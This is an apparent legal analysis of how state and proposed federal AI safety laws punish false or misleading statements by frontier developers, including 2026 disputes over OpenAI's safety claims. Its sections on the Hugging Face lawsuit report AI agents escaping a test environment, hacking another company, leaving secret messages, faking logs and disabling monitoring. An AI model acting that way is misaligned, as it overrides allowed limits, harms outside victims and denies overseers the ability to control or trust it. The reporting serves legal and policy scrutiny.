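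Anthropic supported SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. The committee cautioned that some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

### How the good-faith exemption works

SB 53 exempts a statement only if it was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances", so a plausible statement is not exempt if its author meant to deceive.

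At the fictional company, a faulty script recorded three cases of sabotage as passes. The head of safety honestly reported a score of zero, so she committed no federal crime. Under SB 53, her honesty would satisfy half of the exemption. The other half, reasonableness, would depend on whether a careful company would have checked the script. If the company had promised in its framework that a second team would reproduce every result, and nobody did so, it would probably struggle to argue that the report was reasonable.

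The exemption may also be harder to use when knowledge is spread across a company. If an engineer noticed the fault but kept quiet, federal prosecutors would need to find one person with a guilty mind. But California's Civil Code generally treats a principal as having notice of whatever its agent knows and ought to pass on. The Attorney General could argue that the company knew what its engineer knew, so its statement wasn't made in good faith even though the executive who signed it was sincere.

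SB 53 doesn't say who has to prove good faith. Courts usually place that burden on the party claiming an exemption. That would favour the Attorney General here, because the evidence of what the company believed is in the company's own files.

The exemption also covers only the ban on false and misleading statements, not a developer's separate duty to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. If a developer ran such an assessment and left it out by an honest oversight, the Attorney General could sue over the omission without having to show that the rest of the document was misleading.

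*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that the ban makes any statement about catastrophic risk legally dangerous, so companies are safest avoiding the subject. This is a reasonable worry about interviews and blog posts, where companies can choose to say nothing. It applies less to confidential summaries, which large developers must send, though they can still write as little as possible. The good-faith exemption reduces the danger for a company that speaks candidly and checks its facts, but the company might still have to defend itself in court.

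### True statements that mislead the state

Suppose the fictional company tells California's Office of Emergency Services that "no internal model exceeded our risk threshold in any evaluation this quarter", after a manager postponed an evaluation he expected the model to fail. The company would probably not be convicted under § 1001, because the sentence is literally true, but the Attorney General could argue under SB 53 that it gave officials the false impression that the company had no reason for concern. The manager's message about waiting until the report was out would be strong evidence that the company did not act in good faith.

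The result is less certain if the company says nothing about its monitoring tests. No court has yet defined "misleading" in these laws, but securities law offers a likely model. The law firm Akerman calls Illinois's act "loosely analogous to federal securities laws" because it requires disclosure without deciding which models are acceptable. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a securities rule against misleading statements covers half-truths, which are true statements that leave out critical facts, but not pure omissions, where the speaker says nothing on the subject.

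A summary that describes hacking tests at length but omits the monitoring tests falls between the two. If the company presented it as an overview of its main risks, the omission would probably make it misleading. If the title was "Results of hacking tests", the company could say it had never claimed to cover anything else. The Attorney General would then do better to rely on the duty to summarise any assessment, if the monitoring tests counted as one. Informal tests might not, because the act doesn't define "assessment".

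Securities law also offers a way to assess opinions, which make up much of most safety reports. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a company's statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't untrue merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the speaker omits facts about how it reached that opinion. By the same reasoning, "we believe the risk from internal use is low" could be misleading if the company had run no tests, or if its own safety team had disagreed. That would let the Attorney General challenge words such as "adequate" and "low" without having to prove the true level of risk.

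### New York before and after the amendment

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would pass agreed changes. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It replaced the whole act with a text close to California's law.

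New York's first version, as the law firm Jones Walker summarised it, covered omissions as well as false or materially misleading statements, but only if the developer made them "knowingly" in documents produced under the act. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops "knowingly" and the mention of omissions, and adopts California's wording for the ban and the good-faith exemption.

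The amendment removed the word "knowingly", which helps the Attorney General. Under the first version, a careless executive who never asked for the test logs could have defended herself by saying that she believed her report. Now she must also show that her belief was reasonable. The amendment also extended the ban from documents produced under the act to statements made anywhere, including oral answers and interviews.

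Dropping "omissions" helps developers because the first version could have covered a company that said nothing false but left a failed test out of a required document. Under the final wording, the Attorney General has to show that the missing test made some other statement misleading, or that the document didn't comply with the act's requirements. The ban also now covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework.

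The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports that the first version allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The maximums are now $1 million and $3 million. As in California, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and only large developers have to pay them. The amended law is easier to break and has lower penalties, and a company that weighs the expected cost of a lie would probably prefer it to the original.

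### The Department of Financial Services

Developers in New York will report to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state agency that supervises banks and insurers. Large developers pay for the office through a levy. The office receives the incident reports and internal-use summaries, and it can make rules, a power that Pozza, Scott and White count among the amendment's main features. If the office used that power to specify what a summary must contain, a developer that left out a failed test could no longer say that nobody had asked for it. In California, SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services make rules only about which federal reporting schemes can substitute for the state's.

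New York also makes it easier for a false summary to reach someone who can act on it. The office may send internal-use summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. SB 53 expressly lets California's officials pass on incident reports and employees' complaints, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. California's Attorney General may therefore have to ask for a summary, and would first need some reason to be suspicious.

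New York's act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A developer could argue that the act does not cover a model that runs on servers in Texas and is used only by the developer's staff in San Francisco. That argument would fail if engineers in a New York office also used the model, so coverage may depend on which employees have access.

The act's confidentiality provision also cites the wrong section. It exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421 from the state's freedom of information law, but the duty to send those reports is in section 1422. California's act, from which New York took much of the wording, has the correct reference. A court would probably treat the wrong number as a slip, and the state's general exemption for trade secrets would protect much of the material anyway. Until the error is corrected, though, a journalist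 could at least request the reports.

Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them. A private company must list everyone who holds 5 percent or more, or did so in the previous five years. For a public company, the threshold is 50 percent. The office itself can impose a civil penalty on a developer that submits false information, after notice and a hearing. The provision does not require the false information to be material and has no good-faith exemption. New York can therefore punish a mistake in a list of shareholders more easily than a misleading account of a dangerous model, for which the Attorney General must sue.

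### False filing as a crime

Knowingly submitting a false summary could be a crime under New York's general criminal law, although the RAISE Act itself has no criminal penalties. Under section 175.30 of the Penal Law, a person commits a misdemeanour by presenting a written instrument to a public office while knowing that it contains false information and that the office will keep it in its records. The definition of a written instrument includes computer data, so an electronic summary should qualify. The RAISE Act preserves duties and remedies under other laws and does not exempt summaries from section 175.30.

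The offence becomes a felony, with up to four years in prison, if the person also intended to defraud the state. This intent doesn't require an attempt to take the state's money. In *People v. Kase* (1980), which concerned false papers filed with the State Liquor Authority, a New York appeals court held that intent to frustrate the state's power to carry out its own law was enough. A developer that hid a failed test to avoid an investigation by the office would fit that description fairly well.

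These crimes require a knowing falsehood, so they would rarely cover careless executives or literally true reports. A company is guilty of the felony only if its board or a senior manager took part in the offence or recklessly tolerated it, but it is guilty of the misdemeanour if any employee commits it while acting for the company within the scope of their job. A district attorney can bring the charge, and so can the Attorney General if the head of the department asks.

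The office could strengthen its position by putting an authorised notice at the top of its online form that false statements are punishable. Under section 210.45, knowingly making a false statement in a document that carries such a notice is a misdemeanour. The notice would also warn the person filling in the form, and make it harder for them to claim later that they took the summary for an informal letter.

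California has a similar felony of offering a false instrument for filing in a public office. In *People v. Powers* (2004), an appeals court applied it to false catch records that a fishing boat captain had sent to the state's wildlife agency. Those records followed a set form, and the agency relied on them to manage fish stocks. A prosecutor would have more difficulty applying the law to a free-form summary that the Office of Emergency Services has no duty to review.

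### What Illinois's audits add

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and the Daily Herald reports that the House passed it unanimously and only five senators voted against it. Its ban on false and misleading statements, good-faith exemption and penalties are essentially the same as New York's.

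Illinois's law differs from California's and New York's mainly in requiring large developers to pay for an annual independent audit from January 1, 2028. California's legislators had removed a similar requirement from SB 53 less than a year before Illinois adopted its own. Akerman notes that neither California nor New York has a clear mechanism for checking whether a developer follows its own framework, and describes the audits as Illinois's way of doing so.

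The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check compliance with all of section 10, which includes the duty to send internal-use summaries and the ban on false or misleading statements, as well as the framework requirements. An auditor who does the job properly will therefore have to compare the confidential summaries with the assessments behind them. For the first time, someone outside both the company and the government would have a legal right to see the evidence behind the summaries.

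An auditor examining the postponed evaluation would be entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which should include the test schedule and perhaps the messages about changing it. She would see that the company had planned the evaluation for March and moved it to April. She could then ask why, and she would have to report and explain any material departure from the requirements. If the manager lied to her about his reasons, he would probably cause the company to break the ban a second time, because the ban covers statements about catastrophic risk made to anyone.

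The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer can also require the auditor to read documents on its premises, without copying them or taking notes. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but they make it harder to compare hundreds of test logs with four quarterly summaries. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", a standard that could allow the auditor to leave a misleading sentence unreported.

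Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings, and send the redacted copy to the state. It isn't clear whether officials can see the whole report. One provision gives the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency access on request "with redactions", while another exempts unredacted copies in their possession from public records requests. If a finding about an internal model counts as a trade secret, the officials who enforce the law may never see it.

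The timing of audits is another weakness. An auditor who arrives in December may have to judge a claim about a model as it was in January, though the developer has retrained it many times since. The act requires the developer to keep the audit report for as long as a model is deployed, plus five years, but its definition of deployment excludes models that never leave the company. It doesn't require the developer to preserve the model or the logs.

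Illinois gives its Attorney General a more direct role than California does. Developers send incident reports to both the Attorney General and the emergency agency. The act directs both offices to let only staff who need to know see internal-use summaries, which implies that the Attorney General's staff can read them. A developer that gives false ownership information owes $1,000 for each day it fails to correct it.

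### The three laws compared

Law firms disagree about how much the three laws differ. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. The second view better fits the laws' text on what counts as an unlawful statement. The laws differ mostly in who reads the reports and who checks them.

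| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on false or misleading statements | All frontier developers on catastrophic risk; large ones also on their frameworks | Same | Same |
| Exemption | Statements both made in good faith and reasonable | Same | Same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
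| Who pays | Large frontier developers | Same | Same |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General only | Same | Same |
| Who receives internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Attorney General's access to summaries | No express provision for sharing them | The office must consider sending them | The act implies access |
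| False ownership information | No ownership statement required | The office can impose a penalty after a hearing | $1,000 a day until corrected |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

The same false statement could violate all three laws. Suppose a large developer includes it in each of its four quarterly summaries and sends them to all three states. If each summary counts as one violation in each state, the maximum penalty for the year is $4 million in California and $10 million each in New York and Illinois, or $24 million in total. That is 4.8 percent of the annual revenue at which a developer counts as large, and a much smaller share of revenue for a company that earns tens of billions.

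Neither New York nor Illinois defines a "subsequent" violation, so a company could argue that the $3 million maximum applies only after a court has found it liable once, which would reduce the total to $12 million. California also lets a developer set its own reasonable schedule for the summaries. Reporting twice a year would halve both the number of summaries the state receives and the number of occasions on which the developer could lie.

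## The 2026 disputes over OpenAI's safety statements in California

No court has yet applied SB 53's ban on false and misleading statements, though two disputes involving OpenAI came close in 2026. In February, a watchdog group accused the company of breaking SB 53 when it released a new coding model. In November, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI after its agents hacked another business. OpenAI disputes the accusations in both cases.

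### The watchdog's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, about five weeks after SB 53 came into force. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, its published document setting out the safeguards required at each level of risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, read the framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

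OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified the matter in the safety report published with the model. According to OpenAI, the extra safeguards applied only if a model combined high cyber ability with the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this second ability in its tests, and that its internal experts agreed. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on proxy tests.

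The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and argued that the company should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

The Attorney General could have framed this as two separate violations. SB 53 penalises a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework, and the good-faith exemption doesn't apply to that violation. If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI's sincere belief in another reading would not be a defence. SB 53 also penalises misleading statements about compliance, such as a false claim in a safety report that the safeguards weren't required. The exemption would apply to such a statement if OpenAI's reading was sincere and reasonable. But OpenAI wrote the framework, so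 it couldn't complain, as the Wilmington Trust bankers did, that a regulator had left the rule unclear.

A developer can avoid this kind of dispute fairly easily, because SB 53 lets it change its framework if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

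The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public.

The Midas Project could make its accusation because it had two public documents to compare. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework and, when it releases a new frontier model, a report that summarises its risk assessments. If OpenAI had kept GPT-5.3-Codex for its own programmers, it wouldn't have had to publish the report. Its reasons for leaving out the safeguards might have gone only to the Office of Emergency Services, in an internal-use summary. The Midas Project would then have known the rule but not whether OpenAI had followed it. The release also let outsiders test how long the model could work unaided, which was the main factual question left in the dispute.

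### The Hugging Face lawsuit

In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models left the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, for about two and a half days. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

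Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and sued on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public with assurances that

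- it had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products;
- it monitored its models robustly, and ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight;
- its test environments were secure enough to stop models from breaking out and causing damage.

The state alleges that OpenAI removed protections from its models during experiments, broke its own internal policies, and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. An escape alone wouldn't prove that the assurances were misleading, since a careful company can still have a security failure. OpenAI's claim about oversight may be the easiest to challenge. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

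The state bases this part of its case on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California's Supreme Court explained in *Bank of the West v. Superior Court* (1992) that a practice is fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive members of the public. The state therefore doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone, and the law has no equivalent of SB 53's good-faith exemption. The state also alleges that OpenAI let its agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation.

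The other legal ground, public nuisance, doesn't depend on what OpenAI told anyone. A public nuisance is a harmful condition or activity that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It wants the court to order OpenAI to abate the nuisance, which means ending the danger. Abatement can be expensive. After California courts held three companies liable over lead paint in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), they settled for $305 million.

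The state also seeks an injunction, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Misleading statements to the public can cost far more because a court may count each copy as a separate violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

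A lie in a confidential report would be much harder to challenge under the Unfair Competition Law than a lie told to the public. Only a few officials read such a report, so it is unlikely to deceive members of the public, and there would not be thousands of copies to count as violations.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the company's "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including detailed technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards. This response answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge that OpenAI's earlier assurances were misleading.

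A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued OpenAI in September under the Unfair Competition Law and a state anti-hacking law. Politico's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Private plaintiffs, unlike Bonta, must have lost money or property to sue under the Unfair Competition Law. That requirement is an obstacle for the group, which said that, to its knowledge, no AI agent had hacked it.

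No court had ruled on the state's claims when IBTimes UK reported on them shortly after the filing, and no ruling or settlement has become public since.

### The 80 losses of control

The complaint alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That doesn't mean that agents carried out 80 successful attacks. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. In the statements that news outlets quoted, OpenAI neither confirmed nor disputed the larger figure.

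The gap between 27 and 80 doesn't in itself show that OpenAI misled the public. The company may have had no duty to publish the other incidents, some of which may have been minor. The gap would matter more if OpenAI had presented the 27 as a complete list. In October, it told reporters it had "published our findings" from its review of model activity, but a reader wouldn't necessarily take that to mean all of its findings.

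OpenAI submitted its count confidentially, but Bonta later published it. SB 53's exemption from public records requests doesn't cover answers given in an Attorney General's investigation. Other developers may conclude that candid answers to investigators lead to press coverage, and answer future questions more narrowly.

Outsiders also can't check whether 80 is the full number. If OpenAI had deliberately understated the number, the state might have struggled to punish the lie. The public would not have seen it, so it would hardly count as fraudulent under the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53's ban would apply only if the answer concerned catastrophic risk or OpenAI's compliance with its framework. A false answer under oath could be perjury, but it is unclear from the introduction to the complaint whether OpenAI gave the number under oath.

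A false answer to a federal investigator would be riskier. Singh reports in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs. In that investigation, a knowing and willful lie about the number of incidents could be a crime under § 1001.

### The subpoenas

At the end of September, Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he said it contained "additional questions" about cybersecurity incidents and risks. OpenAI said the next day that it looked forward to providing information.

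The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged "constructively" with the office and will continue to do so.

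Both accounts could be partly true. Companies often withhold material while they negotiate the scope of a subpoena, and Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving this one. But if the state has described the response accurately, OpenAI handed over little that would show what it knew before the attack.

The allegation is also mainly about withholding information, and handing over too few documents isn't a false statement unless the company implies that it has handed over everything. A developer under investigation may therefore be safer refusing to answer than giving a reassuring answer that later proves false.

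### The place of SB 53 in the lawsuit

The lawsuit doesn't appear to seek penalties under SB 53. The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which deals with abating public nuisances. The introduction doesn't mention SB 53, and news reports describe no claim under it. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because a breach of another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. It is unclear from news reports whether the complaint makes that argument.

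Bonta's office could have had several reasons to leave SB 53 out. The ban took effect in January 2026, so it doesn't cover older assurances. The state would also have to connect each assurance to catastrophic risk or to OpenAI's published framework, and address the good-faith exemption. But the allegation that OpenAI broke its own internal policies resembles an SB 53 violation. If those policies were part of the published framework, each failure to follow them could cost OpenAI up to $1 million.

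State officials concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report the attack under SB 53. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mostly support his conclusion. The categories for stolen model weights and loss of control require a death or injury, and nobody has reported either from the attack. The attack also didn't cause harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk.

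The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and whether it applies is less clear. Mission Local reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. KQED says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI's evaluation tested whether models could hack software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the state could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase that no court has interpreted.

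OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. This suggests the company also thinks the current law doesn't cover such incidents well.

The lawsuit is not known to involve a false incident report or internal-use summary. It isn't public whether OpenAI sent the Office of Emergency Services a summary covering the models involved, or what any such summary said. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether "anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

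### Where the evidence came from

The state's case began with evidence that would probably not be available in a case about a confidential report on an internal model. OpenAI had made public claims about its monitoring and test environments, which investigators could compare with events. Hugging Face then disclosed the intrusion, which showed that agents had escaped. The state alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Without a victim, OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice.

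METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated the attack with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI limited their investigation to the 18 days up to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to a hijacked German website, an incident from May that the company had not disclosed.

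None of this evidence fully answers what Calvin called the open question of "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". The state will probably need internal messages and test logs to answer it, and it says these are largely what OpenAI has withheld. The public evidence at least gave Bonta grounds to demand them.

The Attorney General would have had less evidence if the agents had stayed inside the company. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which no outside victim could have disclosed. If OpenAI had published nothing and told the Office of Emergency Services that its monitoring worked, he would have had no public claim to test and little reason to send a subpoena.

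## The FRONTIER Act and other federal bills

Congress could displace the state bans on false statements before any court has applied them. The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced on July 23, 2026, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents. Under the bill, developers would send their confidential reports to the Department of Commerce instead of state offices. But its main rule against false statements covers developers' public reports and not most of their confidential ones.

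### The reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

Commerce has collected confidential reports from AI developers before. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to report their training plans, their measures to protect model weights from theft, and their safety test results. The White House said in January 2024 that Commerce had begun to require these reports. That September, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

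The order had no false-statement clause of its own, but § 1001 covered deliberate lies because the reports went to a federal agency. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, before the bureau had finalised the rule. The FRONTIER Act would put a similar reporting duty into a statute, which a new president couldn't revoke alone.

### What the bill's false-statement rule covers

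The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets duties for three sizes of developer. A frontier developer is any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also has more than $50 million in revenue and spends at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a very large developer, the thresholds over the same period are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. The $50 million threshold is low enough that it would cover well-funded start-ups with very little revenue, which are not subject to California's summary duty.

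Section 4(e) forbids a frontier developer to "knowingly make an inaccurate statement about, or convey a false impression regarding" the subjects of its transparency report, the public report it issues when it releases a new or substantially changed model. Like the state bans, the rule covers statements that are literally true but misleading. It has no materiality requirement, so a developer could in principle break it by knowingly giving the wrong release date.

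The rule also has the usual exemption for statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption matters little here, since a company that knowingly misstates a test result is rarely acting in good faith. Because the rule applies only to knowing misstatements, it probably wouldn't cover a sincere but careless report, though the state bans might.

Section 4(g) covers confidential reporting. Large developers would send an internal-use summary every three months to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. All frontier developers would report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These incidents include any "loss of control" of a model, even if no one is killed or injured. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but if it covers escapes during testing, the 80 losses of control alleged in California's lawsuit could have required 80 confidential reports.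 Section 4(e) doesn't apply to any of these documents, because it covers only "a report under subsection (d)", which is the transparency report.

Section 4(e) covers some confidential text. A developer that keeps a model's release to a customer secret for security reasons may send its transparency report to the Under Secretary and publish it later. A developer that redacts a published report must give the Under Secretary the full version, so section 4(e) probably also covers a false statement in the redacted text. Neither provision covers internal use, because the bill counts a model as deployed only when a third party can use it.

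### How § 1001 would apply

A deliberate lie in an internal-use summary would fall under § 1001, and the bill would make it easier to prosecute than a lie in a voluntary report to CAISI. The developer would be reporting to a federal agency under a federal law, so it couldn't seriously dispute jurisdiction. Materiality would also be easier to prove. Unlike California's office, the Under Secretary would have to review every report that a developer files through the channel, including the summaries. Section 8 would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, so a developer would struggle to argue that its summary couldn't influence an agency decision.

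The weaknesses of § 1001 would remain. The fictional company could still make its true but misleading claim about its latest 50 test runs. The bill requires only "a summary of an assessment", and that requirement is probably too vague to support a concealment charge. The Under Secretary could help by regulating the format of submissions. A form that required the number of failed tests would turn many omissions into false answers.

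### Whether the daily penalty covers a false summary

Section 4(j) may offer a second way to punish a false summary. It sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a frontier developer that "violates this section", and each day a violation continues counts separately. That section includes the duty to send summaries, but the bill doesn't specify whether a false summary breaches that duty.

The argument for the penalty is that a document that misreports an assessment isn't a summary of it. If the company's assessment found three cases of interference and its summary reports none, the company would still owe the Under Secretary a summary. Courts have read other filing duties this way. In *GAF v. Milstein* (1971), a case about a family's duty to disclose its shareholding in a company, the Second Circuit held that a duty to file implies a duty to file truthful statements. On this reading, the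 violation would continue until the company corrected the summary. If that took 90 days, the maximum penalty would be $90 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove knowledge, and the good-faith exemption wouldn't apply.

Those last consequences are also a good reason to doubt the argument. The bill punishes a developer for a falsehood in a public report only if the falsehood was knowing, so it would be strange if the drafters meant to treat an honest mistake in a confidential summary more harshly. If every reporting duty already included a duty of accuracy, section 4(e) would be almost pointless, because a false transparency report would breach section 4(d) anyway. Several other provisions of the bill also expressly address false information. In *Russello v. United States* (1983), the Supreme Court said it generally presumes that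 Congress acts deliberately when it includes wording in one part of a statute and omits it from another.

A court might well distinguish between an invented summary and a slanted one. A company that made up its results has arguably sent no summary at all, but one that reported its real results selectively has still sent a summary, so the penalty probably wouldn't apply. The slanted summary is the more likely danger, and it could fall outside both § 1001 and section 4(j). Congress could fix this by adding a few words to section 4(e) to cover the confidential reports.

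The bill is much clearer about false ownership information. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them, and section 4(k) sets a penalty of $10,000 a day for false information in it, ten times the figure in Illinois. The penalty clause does not require that the false information be material or that the developer know it is false.

### Auditors and licensed verifiers

Large developers would have to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor would see all reasonably necessary materials, but would check only whether the developer had followed its frontier AI framework. The auditor could therefore finish the audit without comparing a summary with the assessment it summarizes, which an auditor in Illinois could not do.

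Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. It would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, and the bill expressly includes risks from internal use. It would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, it would send its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit them first. The developer and the verifier would have to keep the supporting materials for five years.

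Verification is probably the bill's best protection against a false summary. The verifier has no specific duty to check the summaries, but the Under Secretary could compare them with the verifier's reports. If the fictional company reported no interference and the verifier had found three cases, someone at Commerce might notice. But only the few companies in the top tier would have a verifier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on an internal model and sold little would not.

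Section 5 also bars a verifier from knowingly making a material misrepresentation or omission in its reports. The bill sets no fine for this, but the Under Secretary's regulations must provide for revoking the verifier's licence, and § 1001 would cover a deliberate lie. Developers face a stricter rule for the "post-assessment report" they send to the Under Secretary after each assessment. A material misrepresentation or omission in that report carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, even without proof that the developer knew of it.

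| Document | Rule on false statements | Knowledge required? | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | No inaccurate statements or false impressions | Yes | $1 million per violation per day |
| Incident report | No express rule | Unclear | Possibly $1 million per violation per day |
| Internal-use summary | No express rule | Unclear | Possibly $1 million per violation per day |
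| Ownership statement | No false information | No | $10,000 a day |
| Developer's post-assessment report | No material misrepresentation or omission | No | $1 million per violation per day |
| Verifier's report | No material misrepresentation or omission | Yes | None, but the verifier can lose its licence |

It is odd that the strict rule covers post-assessment reports while no express rule covers the internal-use summary. The post-assessment report mostly summarises the verifier's findings, which the Under Secretary has already received from the verifier, so a developer would be foolish to lie in it. The internal-use summary describes things that the Under Secretary may have no other way of knowing.

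### What would happen to the state bans

Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. The argument that a state's obligations aren't "new" if they predate the federal law looks weak, because the clause bars states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them. The argument that a ban on lying isn't an obligation to disclose anything also looks weak, because the transparency area covers what developers disclose to "any State, member of the public, or other person".

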